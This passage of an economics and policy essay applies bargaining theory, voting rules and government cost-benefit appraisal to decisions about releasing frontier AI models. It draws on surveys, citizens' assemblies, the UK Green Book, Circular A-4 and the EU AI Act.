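Lotteries bring the Nash and egalitarian solutions closer together. With the race as the disagreement point, the Nash solution would give open release a chance of about 53% and the levy 47%. The egalitarian solution would give open release 35% and the levy 65%, which raises the smallest expected gain to 11.1. Neither solution gives staged access any chance. After the draw, however, the workers still end up at either 30 or 44. A company could get similar averages without a lottery by starting with the levy and switching to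 open release later, provided welfare adds up evenly over time.

### The advantage of a good fallback

Suppose two people can share $100, value every dollar equally and get nothing if they disagree. Both solutions give each of them $50. If one of them could earn $40 elsewhere, both solutions give her $70 and the other person $30.

The same thing happens in the example if groups can transfer welfare one for one. Open release has a total welfare of 300, and with free transfers both solutions split the surplus over the disagreement point equally. Starting from Hold, every group gains 12, so the workers end at 62 and the owners at 92. Starting from the race, every group gains 16.4, so the workers end at about 44 and the owners at about 106. The system and the total are the same in both cases, but the workers end almost 18 points lower when starting from the race because they would be worse off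 there than under Hold if talks failed.

This seems right as a prediction of what people will sign, since owners who can get 90 from a race won't accept 85. But it is a serious objection to using the bargain as a standard of fairness, especially when one side has made the other's fallback worse. A company that prepares for a race improves its position in the talks by threatening the workers' position. It also has a reason to exaggerate what it would gain from a race. If the owners persuaded everyone that the race would bring them 96, the levy, which gives them only 95, would no longer be eligible.

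Governments can use the same mechanism to help the weaker side. Suppose a law guaranteed workers a welfare level of 35 even in a race. Open release would no longer be eligible because it leaves them at 30, and Nash's solution would be the levy. Workers would then have 44, so the guarantee would help them without ever being used.

Both formulas also assume that every party can block a deal. The owners can, because they have the system. It is much harder to see how sick people or workers in other countries could stop a release, so real negotiations would probably treat them worse than either formula does.

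### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Bostrom and colleagues argued that countries should agree to share the gains from superintelligence while the winner is still uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) calculates how much they would lose by waiting. In its main example, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each country values resources by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

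At even odds, each country values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each 5,000. Only 200 of the 10,000 units are needed to make a deal worthwhile for both countries, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. The next table shows how this surplus shrinks as the odds become less even. Its last column applies Nash's formula to Forethought's numbers.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal | Weaker side's units under Nash's formula |
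|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,016 | about 1,150 |
| 95% | 3,688 | about 620 |
| 99% | 879 | about 155 |

Suppose the odds are even now, but next year one country will have a 90% chance, and neither knows which. If they wait, the surplus falls from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever country leads. Forethought proves that this holds in general, provided that both sides update sensibly on the same information. News can bring the odds closer together, but on average the surplus gained that way is smaller than the loss when they move apart. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, and the weaker country can then offer it a larger share to sign at once.

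These results depend heavily on the logarithm. If both countries valued every unit equally, there would be almost no surplus to share. The logarithm also makes deals fairly resistant to overconfidence. If each country put its own chance at 80%, the two together would need only about 3,200 of the 10,000 units. At 95% each, they would need more than 12,000, so no deal would be possible.

Enforcement is a harder problem, since no court stands above the two countries and whichever gets far enough ahead could break the deal and take everything. Forethought suggests the countries could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, as in nuclear arms control, or jointly build AI systems that enforce the terms. They could also agree for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's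 resources would be worth. But with a short deal, each side may again race to be the stronger one when it expires. Forethought concludes that sharing between great powers is the most promising kind of early deal and also the least tractable.

The main worry is lock-in, where people make lasting decisions about enormous resources before they have had time to learn or reflect. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and quickly sold their vouchers cheaply to a small group of insiders. To prevent similar mistakes in deals between individuals, Forethought considers tests of understanding, clauses that cancel ill-judged deals, and a cap on how much people can stake, such as 10% of their future claim.

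Readers raised further objections in the discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026). One reader feared that two lasting powers would threaten or fight each other, and preferred a single superintelligence built jointly. Michael Dickens thought that countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus that it can be safe. His objection is serious because Forethought's numbers include no chance of a system escaping both countries' control. Owen Cotton-Barratt asked why the parties should fix terms now instead of agreeing on principles for wiser people to interpret later. Agreeing only on principles would reduce the danger of lock-in, but vague terms might not bind a country that had already won.

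### Majority voting

If each of the five groups votes for whichever rule gives it more welfare, open release beats every other rule head to head. It wins 3–2 against the levy, 4–1 against staged access and 3–2 against Hold. An option that beats all others in this way is called a Condorcet winner.

Majority voting does not require comparing welfare between people, because each voter only has to know which of two options they prefer. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, when there are just two options, it is also the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. People who lose a fair vote have at least had an equal say, which the workers would not have if the company simply announced a release.

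A majority vote doesn't measure how much people gain or lose. Suppose open release gave the owners 96 instead of 132. They would still vote for it over the levy, which gives them 95, and it would still win 3–2. But the winners would gain 11 points in total, while the losers would lose 22.

The result also depends on the size of each group. The example makes the groups equal in size, which gives the owners a fifth of the votes, but in reality there are far fewer owners. If their votes were negligible, open release would tie 2–2 with both the levy and Hold.

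The result also depends on who may vote. In a national election, the excluded would have no vote because they live abroad, and open release would beat the levy 3–1. A local vote can leave out people on the other side of the issue. On 3 November 2026, American voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved five full bans and twelve partial ones, eleven of them in Ohio across both types. Residents live next to the buildings, but most people who use the AI systems inside them live elsewhere and had no vote.

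People may not vote for their own interests, either. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally and 49% bad, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Apparently, some people think AI is good for them but bad for society. If users in the example voted for what they thought was best for society, the majority for open release could disappear.

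### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Two small changes would leave the example without a Condorcet winner. If the users got 65 instead of 70 under open release, and the ill got 30 instead of 34 under the levy, staged access would beat the levy 3–2, the levy would beat open release 3–2, and open release would beat staged access 4–1. The majority's preferences would then form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

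Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner, because whichever of the three rules is left out of the first vote wins. If the first vote is between staged access and the levy, staged access wins but then loses to open release. If the first vote is between open release and staged access, open release wins but then loses to the levy.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that changing the voting method can't solve every problem of this kind. His theorem applies to any method that turns people's rankings of at least three options into one consistent group ranking, whatever those rankings are. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

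- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Many practical methods break the second condition. Under the Borda count, each voter gives three points to their favourite of four options, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last, and tied options share their points. With the original numbers, open release gets 10 points and the levy 9. If staged access is removed from the list, a first place is worth two points and the two rules tie at 6 points each, even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

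Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings, so it doesn't show that every group decision is arbitrary. Adding up people's welfare levels avoids the theorem by using more information, but this requires that welfare be comparable between people. Anyone who distrusts such comparisons has to accept that some choices will depend on the voting method or the agenda.

### Supermajorities

A higher threshold protects minorities and can prevent cycles. With four options, no cycle is possible if each change requires more than three-quarters of the votes. In a cycle of four, fewer than a quarter of the voters would oppose each step, so at least one voter would have supported all four steps, which nobody with a consistent ranking could do.

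But a supermajority rule favours whatever is already in place. Suppose Hold is in place and any change needs the votes of two-thirds of the five groups. The levy passes with four votes, while staged access and open release fail with three each. Once the levy is in place, open release again gets only three votes and can't replace it. If staged access had been in place at the start, open release would have replaced it by four votes to one, and the levy would have failed.

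How abstentions are counted can also change the result. The workers get 50 under both Hold and staged access, so they might abstain. If a change needs two-thirds of the votes cast, staged access then beats Hold with three votes out of four. Open release can replace staged access at the next vote, although it would have lost a direct vote against Hold. The workers could prevent this by voting against staged access, but only if they foresaw the second vote.

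Voters seem reluctant to give minorities this much power. In November 2026, voters in North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah rejected their legislatures' proposals to require 60% support for certain ballot measures, Edwards reports in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*.

### What people choose when asked about AI

No country has held a vote on how to release a frontier model, but researchers have asked people about similar trade-offs. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The researchers randomly varied whether the proposals aimed at people's safety or innovation, whether governments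 or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so the safety proposal must have won roughly 60% of the time when the aims differed. That would be a clear majority in a referendum but would miss a two-thirds threshold. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, more modest in India, and not statistically significant in China.

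Well-educated, high-earning managers and professionals favoured safety less strongly than other people, so those who usually write the rules may have different views from the public. People in the United States and China also lacked the preference for international rules found in the other countries, which is a discouraging sign for a deal between the two.

The experiment shows what people prefer, but not how much they would give up for it. Respondents did not see how many months a treatment would be delayed or how many jobs a rule would save. Someone who generally prefers safety to innovation could still prefer open release to Hold after seeing the figures for people who are ill.

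Opinion polls have the same limitation, and their results depend on the options respondents are given. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and the most common answer was to slow down. These results suggest more support for something between Hold and open release than for either one.

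Voters who agree on the pace of AI development may still disagree about who should oversee it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid advancement. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Under a plurality rule, the industry would oversee itself, even though 72% of voters didn't choose it.

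Citizens' assemblies give people time to learn about a subject before they choose. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 177 were willing and available to attend, and the organisers used a weighted lottery to select 40 of them with a mix of ages, education levels and political views. The 40 members spent four days hearing experts, debating in small groups and drafting 20 proposals.

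One proposal was a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. In the earlier questionnaire, preventing unemployment and supporting workers had received only 9% of the choices for Switzerland's AI priorities. Work may have gained prominence because of the discussion, or because the assembly could select five broad issues while each questionnaire respondent could name only two priorities.

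Participants also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. However, the exit survey covered only 39 of them, and their views might have changed over those weeks without any debate. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used a stronger design for its discussion of Colorado's AI law in October 2025. It compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67.

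Neither exercise asked people to choose between rules for releasing a frontier model. The Swiss assembly also drew all its members from one prosperous region, so nobody in it represented people like the excluded group in the example, who do better under the levy than under any other rule.

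## How governments compare options for AI rules

Before a government adopts a rule for AI, its officials usually write an impact assessment, which compares the proposal with some alternatives and with doing nothing. The method comes from the compensation tests, since officials mostly add up gains and losses in money, but they also have to report effects that those totals don't include.

### From a baseline to a preferred option

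British officials follow *The Green Book* (2026), a manual that HM Treasury, the finance ministry, reissued in February. It applies to public spending and to the assessments that accompany new regulations.

Officials begin with a baseline called "business as usual", the outcome they expect if the government does nothing. For an AI rule, this baseline is Hold only if companies would keep their systems in-house without a rule. If they would instead rush to release, the baseline is the unregulated race, and compared with that, even open release looks like a gain for all five groups. The Treasury's baseline is a forecast, so it doesn't depend on who is to blame for the race.

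Next, officials draw up a long list of options and cut it to about five. Business as usual always stays on the list, but every other option must meet the government's objectives, so the wording of those objectives can determine which options remain. For example, if the aim is to give patients access to a new system, officials will reject a legal ban on release before comparing its costs with its benefits.

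Officials then put a price on as many effects as they can. They start from market prices, and where there are none they look at what people do, what people say they would pay, or how satisfied people are with their lives. Life satisfaction can be measured in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. A WELLBY has the same price whoever gets it, so adding up WELLBYs, unlike adding up what people would pay, comes close to the plain sum of welfare.

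Costs and benefits count for less the later they occur. At the Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5% a year, a benefit of £1,000 in five years counts as £842 today. An option's net present social value is its total discounted benefits minus its total discounted costs.

Some effects have no credible price, and the Treasury gives national security as an example. Officials count such effects in other units or describe them in words. They can also calculate a switching value, which is the value at which an assumption would change the conclusion. Suppose a scheme for vetting customers costs £40 million more than its priced benefits. It is worthwhile if the extra security is worth more than that, which a minister can be asked to judge.

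The last step is to show who gains and who loses. The Treasury treats taxes, grants and fines as transfers, so a levy that takes £1 billion from owners and gives it to displaced workers doesn't change the national total. Officials can see its effect only in the analysis by group.

Two of the Treasury's default assumptions suit frontier AI badly. The Treasury tells officials to ignore changes in national output, because most proposals are too small to affect it, and to assume that a proposal doesn't raise total employment. This is sensible for a new road, because its builders would probably have worked elsewhere. But a frontier release might affect a whole economy, and an official who followed the default wouldn't count the jobs saved by a rule protecting translators as a gain in national employment. The Treasury allows exceptions on employment if the evidence is compelling and the department's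 chief economist approves.

The preferred option is the one with the best "value for money", which HM Treasury defines as a balanced judgement about priced and unpriced effects, risks, public spending and distribution. The Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) explains that an option can pass even if its priced benefits are smaller than its costs. That seems right, since the effects that are hardest to price may be the most important. But two ministers can then read the same table and choose different rules without either making a mistake, and neither has to state how much weight they give to a worker's loss.

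### Scores and fixed targets

In some assessments, officials mark each option on several criteria and add up the weighted marks. Suppose they give the levy 7 out of 10 for health and 7 for jobs, and give open release 10 and 2. With equal weights, the levy scores 7 and open release scores 6. If health gets 70% of the weight, the levy still scores 7 but open release scores 7.6. Nobody can check whether either set of weights is right, because a step from 6 to 7 has no fixed meaning.

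The Treasury recommends against this kind of scoring but accepts a more careful version for shortening the long list. In that version, experts weight each criterion by how much the options differ on it. For example, if every option would treat nearly the same number of patients, health gets little weight, however much people value it in general.

Cost-effectiveness analysis measures costs in money but not the main benefit. It works best when the government has already chosen a target. Suppose a model must refuse 99% of dangerous requests in biology, and the government could achieve this with a filter for £30 million or by vetting every customer for £50 million. The filter is more cost-effective, provided the £30 million includes the time lost by researchers whom the filter blocks by mistake. But the comparison doesn't show whether meeting the target is worth £30 million.

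### Distributional weights

Since an extra pound usually does more for a poor household than for a rich one, officials can multiply each group's gains and losses by a weight:

weight = (national median income / the group's median income)^e

The elasticity e measures how quickly extra income loses value as a person gets richer. A person on half the median income gets a weight of 2^e. The Treasury sets e at 1.3, so £100 for that person counts as about £246, and £100 for someone on twice the median counts as about £41. Officials adjust incomes for household size and make-up before applying the formula.

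The effect on the example can be large. In the discussion of compensation tests, the switch from staged access to the levy failed by $21,000 because the owners would pay $5,000 for a point of welfare, while the ill and the excluded would pay only $500. Suppose the workers and users have the median income, the ill and the excluded have half the median, and the owners have five times the median.

| Elasticity | Weight at half the median | Weight at five times the median | Net gain from switching to the levy |
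|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (no weights) | 1 | 1 | −$21,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | $5,000 |
| 1.25 | 2.38 | 0.13 | $8,900 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.12 | $9,700 |

The levy comes out ahead at any elasticity above about 0.72. At exactly 1, the weights cancel the differences in what people would pay, so the result matches the plain sum of welfare. The levy leads by 5 points on that measure. Above 1, with these incomes, the weights also give some priority to the poor.

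The Treasury, however, normally counts only effects on UK residents, and the excluded live abroad. If the other four groups live in Britain and officials leave out the excluded, the levy loses by about $1,400 at an elasticity of 1.3. It would need an elasticity of about 1.5 to break even. The choice of whose losses to count therefore affects the result more than any plausible dispute about the elasticity.

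### Official positions in Britain, the United States and the EU

The Treasury requires officials who use weights to show the unweighted figures beside the weighted ones. It uses an elasticity of 1.3 for the weights, but its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1 for comparing people now with richer people in the future. *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury by Freeman and Groom (2026), recommended 1.25 for both purposes and gave 1 to 1.5 as the plausible range. Moving from 1.3 to 1.25 would lower the weight for someone on half the median income only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.38.

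American agencies follow Circular A-4, instructions from the White House budget office. As McKenney explains in *Updating Circular A-4*, agencies express costs and benefits in dollars and look for the option with the highest net benefits. They can separately examine who receives those benefits. A revision in November 2023 also let agencies use distributional weights. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules starting in March 2024 and to the remaining final rules starting in January 2025.

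The budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 version, according to Susan Dudley, who studies regulation at George Washington University. Federal agencies could therefore use weights in new proposals for less than a year.

The European Commission has no equivalent of the British formula. In its 2021 Better Regulation guidelines, it asked officials to compare options on effectiveness, efficiency and coherence, and to identify who is affected and how. The accompanying toolbox covers cost-benefit analysis, cost-effectiveness analysis and scoring options against several criteria. The Treasury is much more sceptical of that last method.

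### Should regulators use weights?

The best argument for weights is that an unweighted total favours whoever can pay the most, so leaving weights out isn't neutral. Manski wants economists to state their social welfare function openly, and quotes Atkinson's description of the Kaldor–Hicks approach as one of several "avoidance strategies". Using weights makes the judgement explicit, so critics can object to the number.

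Kaplow and Shavell's tax argument counts against weights only where a government will actually tax the winners. Data is a more practical difficulty. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses the modelling and data problems that the 2023 circular raised.

Weighting costs by income is especially hard for an AI rule, because the company that pays for compliance may pass the cost on. Suppose a safety test costs £10 million. The Treasury's elasticity gives more weight to costs that fall on poorer people. If the company's owners bear the cost and have five times the median income, it counts as about £1.2 million. If the company raises its prices and the cost falls on customers with half the median income, it counts as about £25 million. The weighted cost differs by a factor of 20 depending on who ends up paying, and officials usually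 have to guess who that will be.

Income weights can also distort comparisons when a rule saves lives. Agencies generally use one value for preventing a death, regardless of the person's income. If officials then multiply that value by an income weight, preventing the death of someone on half the median income counts 2.46 times as much as preventing the death of someone on the median income. The declining value of money doesn't justify this extra weight, because using one value for everyone already removes the advantage of being able to pay more. A prioritarian might still defend some extra weight.

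The British practice of showing both totals looks like a reasonable compromise, provided officials also show how the weighted total changes under different assumptions about who pays.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in April 2021, together with the proposed law. It compared business as usual with these options:

| Option | What it would have required |
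|---|---|
| 1 | A voluntary labelling scheme |
| 2 | Separate rules for each sector |
| 3 | Mandatory rules for high-risk AI in every sector |
| 3+ | Option 3, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI |
| 4 | Mandatory rules for all AI |

"High-risk" covers uses such as screening job applicants, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission chose option 3+.

Its cost figures were for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000. Meeting the requirements would cost the supplier about €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these come to 5% to 9% of the system's price. Organisations using such systems would also spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time to oversee them.

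The Commission didn't put a comparable monetary value on the benefits, which were mainly better protection of safety and fundamental rights and more trust in AI, so it couldn't show that option 3+ had the highest net benefits. Instead, it argued that mandatory rules were necessary to achieve its objectives and that limiting them to high-risk systems kept costs low. This argument is closer to cost-effectiveness analysis than to cost-benefit analysis, although the Commission had no measured target, such as a number of wrongful rejections to prevent.

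That is a defensible way to choose between options 3+ and 4 if most of the harm comes from high-risk uses. It is less convincing as an argument for mandatory rules over voluntary labels, because that choice depends heavily on the size of the benefit. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the first draft in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021.

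The assessment distinguished between suppliers, users, small firms and public authorities. It didn't estimate gains and losses by income, or for people who would wait longer for a useful product. Someone who wanted to apply maximin, or find the strongest individual complaint, would have to make almost all the necessary estimates themselves.

We can also learn little from it about frontier models. The 2021 proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties in later negotiations, so the Commission's figures of a few thousand euros per system do not estimate what they cost or prevent.

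The National Law Review reported that amendments to the Act, which took effect in July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The delay gives suppliers more time but makes job applicants wait longer for protection. This is a loss for applicants if the baseline is the original timetable, but not if it is the years before the Act.

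### An American example

In 2024, California's privacy agency assessed a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions about people. It estimated that the rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The agency later narrowed the rules and lowered its estimate to about $1.2 billion.

Most of the benefits to which the assessment gave a monetary value came from less cybercrime. They are a good reason to require audits, but they don't show that the rules on automated decisions are worthwhile, because being wrongly refused a job or a loan by an algorithm is a different kind of harm. Assessing a package only as a whole can hide a weak component if another is strong. Testing each part separately would avoid this.

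The agency reported costs to businesses and effects on employment in the state but didn't weight them by income. It also compared the package with a stricter and a more lenient alternative, as California requires for major regulations. But political and legal pressure over the rules' scope and cost did much more to narrow them after the assessment than any formula for social welfare did.

### Can cost-benefit analysis set a risk threshold?

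These assessments concern harms that happen often enough for officials to count. Frontier developers and their regulators also have to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept. Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies define explicit risk thresholds and use them to help set limits on capabilities. They thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to base release decisions on directly.

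Cost-benefit analysis can supply such a threshold. If a release brings benefits worth B and a catastrophe would cost L, the release is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is below about B/L. With benefits of £20 billion and a loss of £2 trillion, the threshold is 1%.

The same reasoning applies to each safeguard. Suppose one safeguard costs £1 billion and cuts the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents an expected loss of £2 billion, so the company should adopt it. If a second safeguard costs the same but cuts the risk only from 0.1% to 0.07%, it prevents an expected loss of £600 million, so it isn't worth adopting. The acceptable risk is the risk that remains when the next safeguard costs more than it saves.

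This threshold rises with the benefits, unlike a fixed ceiling. A company can justify more danger to the public by making a more profitable product, even if the people in danger never buy it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, limits this trade by combining the two approaches. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. Below that limit, companies must still reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they save. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the same limit would be a 0.01% chance per year.

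In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns for less regulation, argues that governments should judge AI rules by the ordinary principles of regulatory analysis. He complains that many proposals lack evidence that a problem exists or that their solution would work. He would prioritize existential risks when someone has shown that the danger is large enough.

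A demand for evidence from past cases is fair for a rule on recruitment software, where officials can examine earlier decisions. For extinction, waiting for such evidence could mean acting too late. A regulator can still ask for evidence from tests and near misses, but it has to act on probabilities it can't check against a record of past extinctions.

### When rare catastrophes dominate the sum

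The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known version of the objection that cost-benefit analysis fails for rare catastrophes. In 2009, writing about climate change, he argued that if the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as its size increases, the expected loss has no limit.

| Loss | Probability | Expected loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| £10 billion | 1% | £100 million |
| £100 billion | 0.2% | £200 million |
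| £1 trillion | 0.04% | £400 million |
| £10 trillion | 0.008% | £800 million |

Each disaster is ten times as large as the one before but only one-fifth as likely, so it adds twice as much to the total. The total depends mainly on where the analyst ends the table, and the last row has the least evidence.

One reply is that no real loss is infinite. Even to avoid a disaster, people can't pay more than they have, so the sum has an upper limit. But the limit may be so high that almost any safeguard passes, particularly if the analyst counts future generations. Broughel warns against "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous harm is supposed to justify any demand. The warning is reasonable for an invented probability of one in a trillion, but much weaker against the far higher estimates in the survey by Saeri and colleagues.

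I think the objection is stronger against using a single expected total than against cost-benefit reasoning as a whole. A regulator can still calculate a switching value. If a safeguard costs £1 billion and a catastrophe would cost £2 trillion, the safeguard has to cut the risk by at least 0.05 percentage points to justify its cost. Experts who disagree widely about the total risk might still agree that it does. The approach fails when some experts estimate a reduction above that figure and others estimate one below it, because someone then has to decide how cautious to be.

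British practice can also undervalue rules that reduce the risk of catastrophe. The Treasury recognises that ordinary ranges of uncertainty often miss extreme risks, and asks officials to consider them. But its 3.5% discount rate includes 1 percentage point for catastrophic and systemic risks that appraisals normally leave out, on the reasoning that society should consume more in the near term if disaster may be coming. That percentage point cuts the present value of a £1 billion benefit in 30 years from £477 million to £356 million. This makes sense for a bridge, which can't affect the danger, but it is perverse for a safety rule meant to reduce the danger, unless officials count the lower risk separately as a benefit.

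Freeman and Groom recommended a lower rate, 1.5%, for projects that insure society against severe disasters, such as pandemic preparations. At that rate, the same £1 billion would count as £640 million. There is a good case for treating a rule that made an AI catastrophe less likely similarly. But the Treasury's standard period for assessing regulations is eleven years. Unless officials agree on a longer period, the assessment would leave out the benefit of preventing a catastrophe in the twelfth year, whatever the discount rate.
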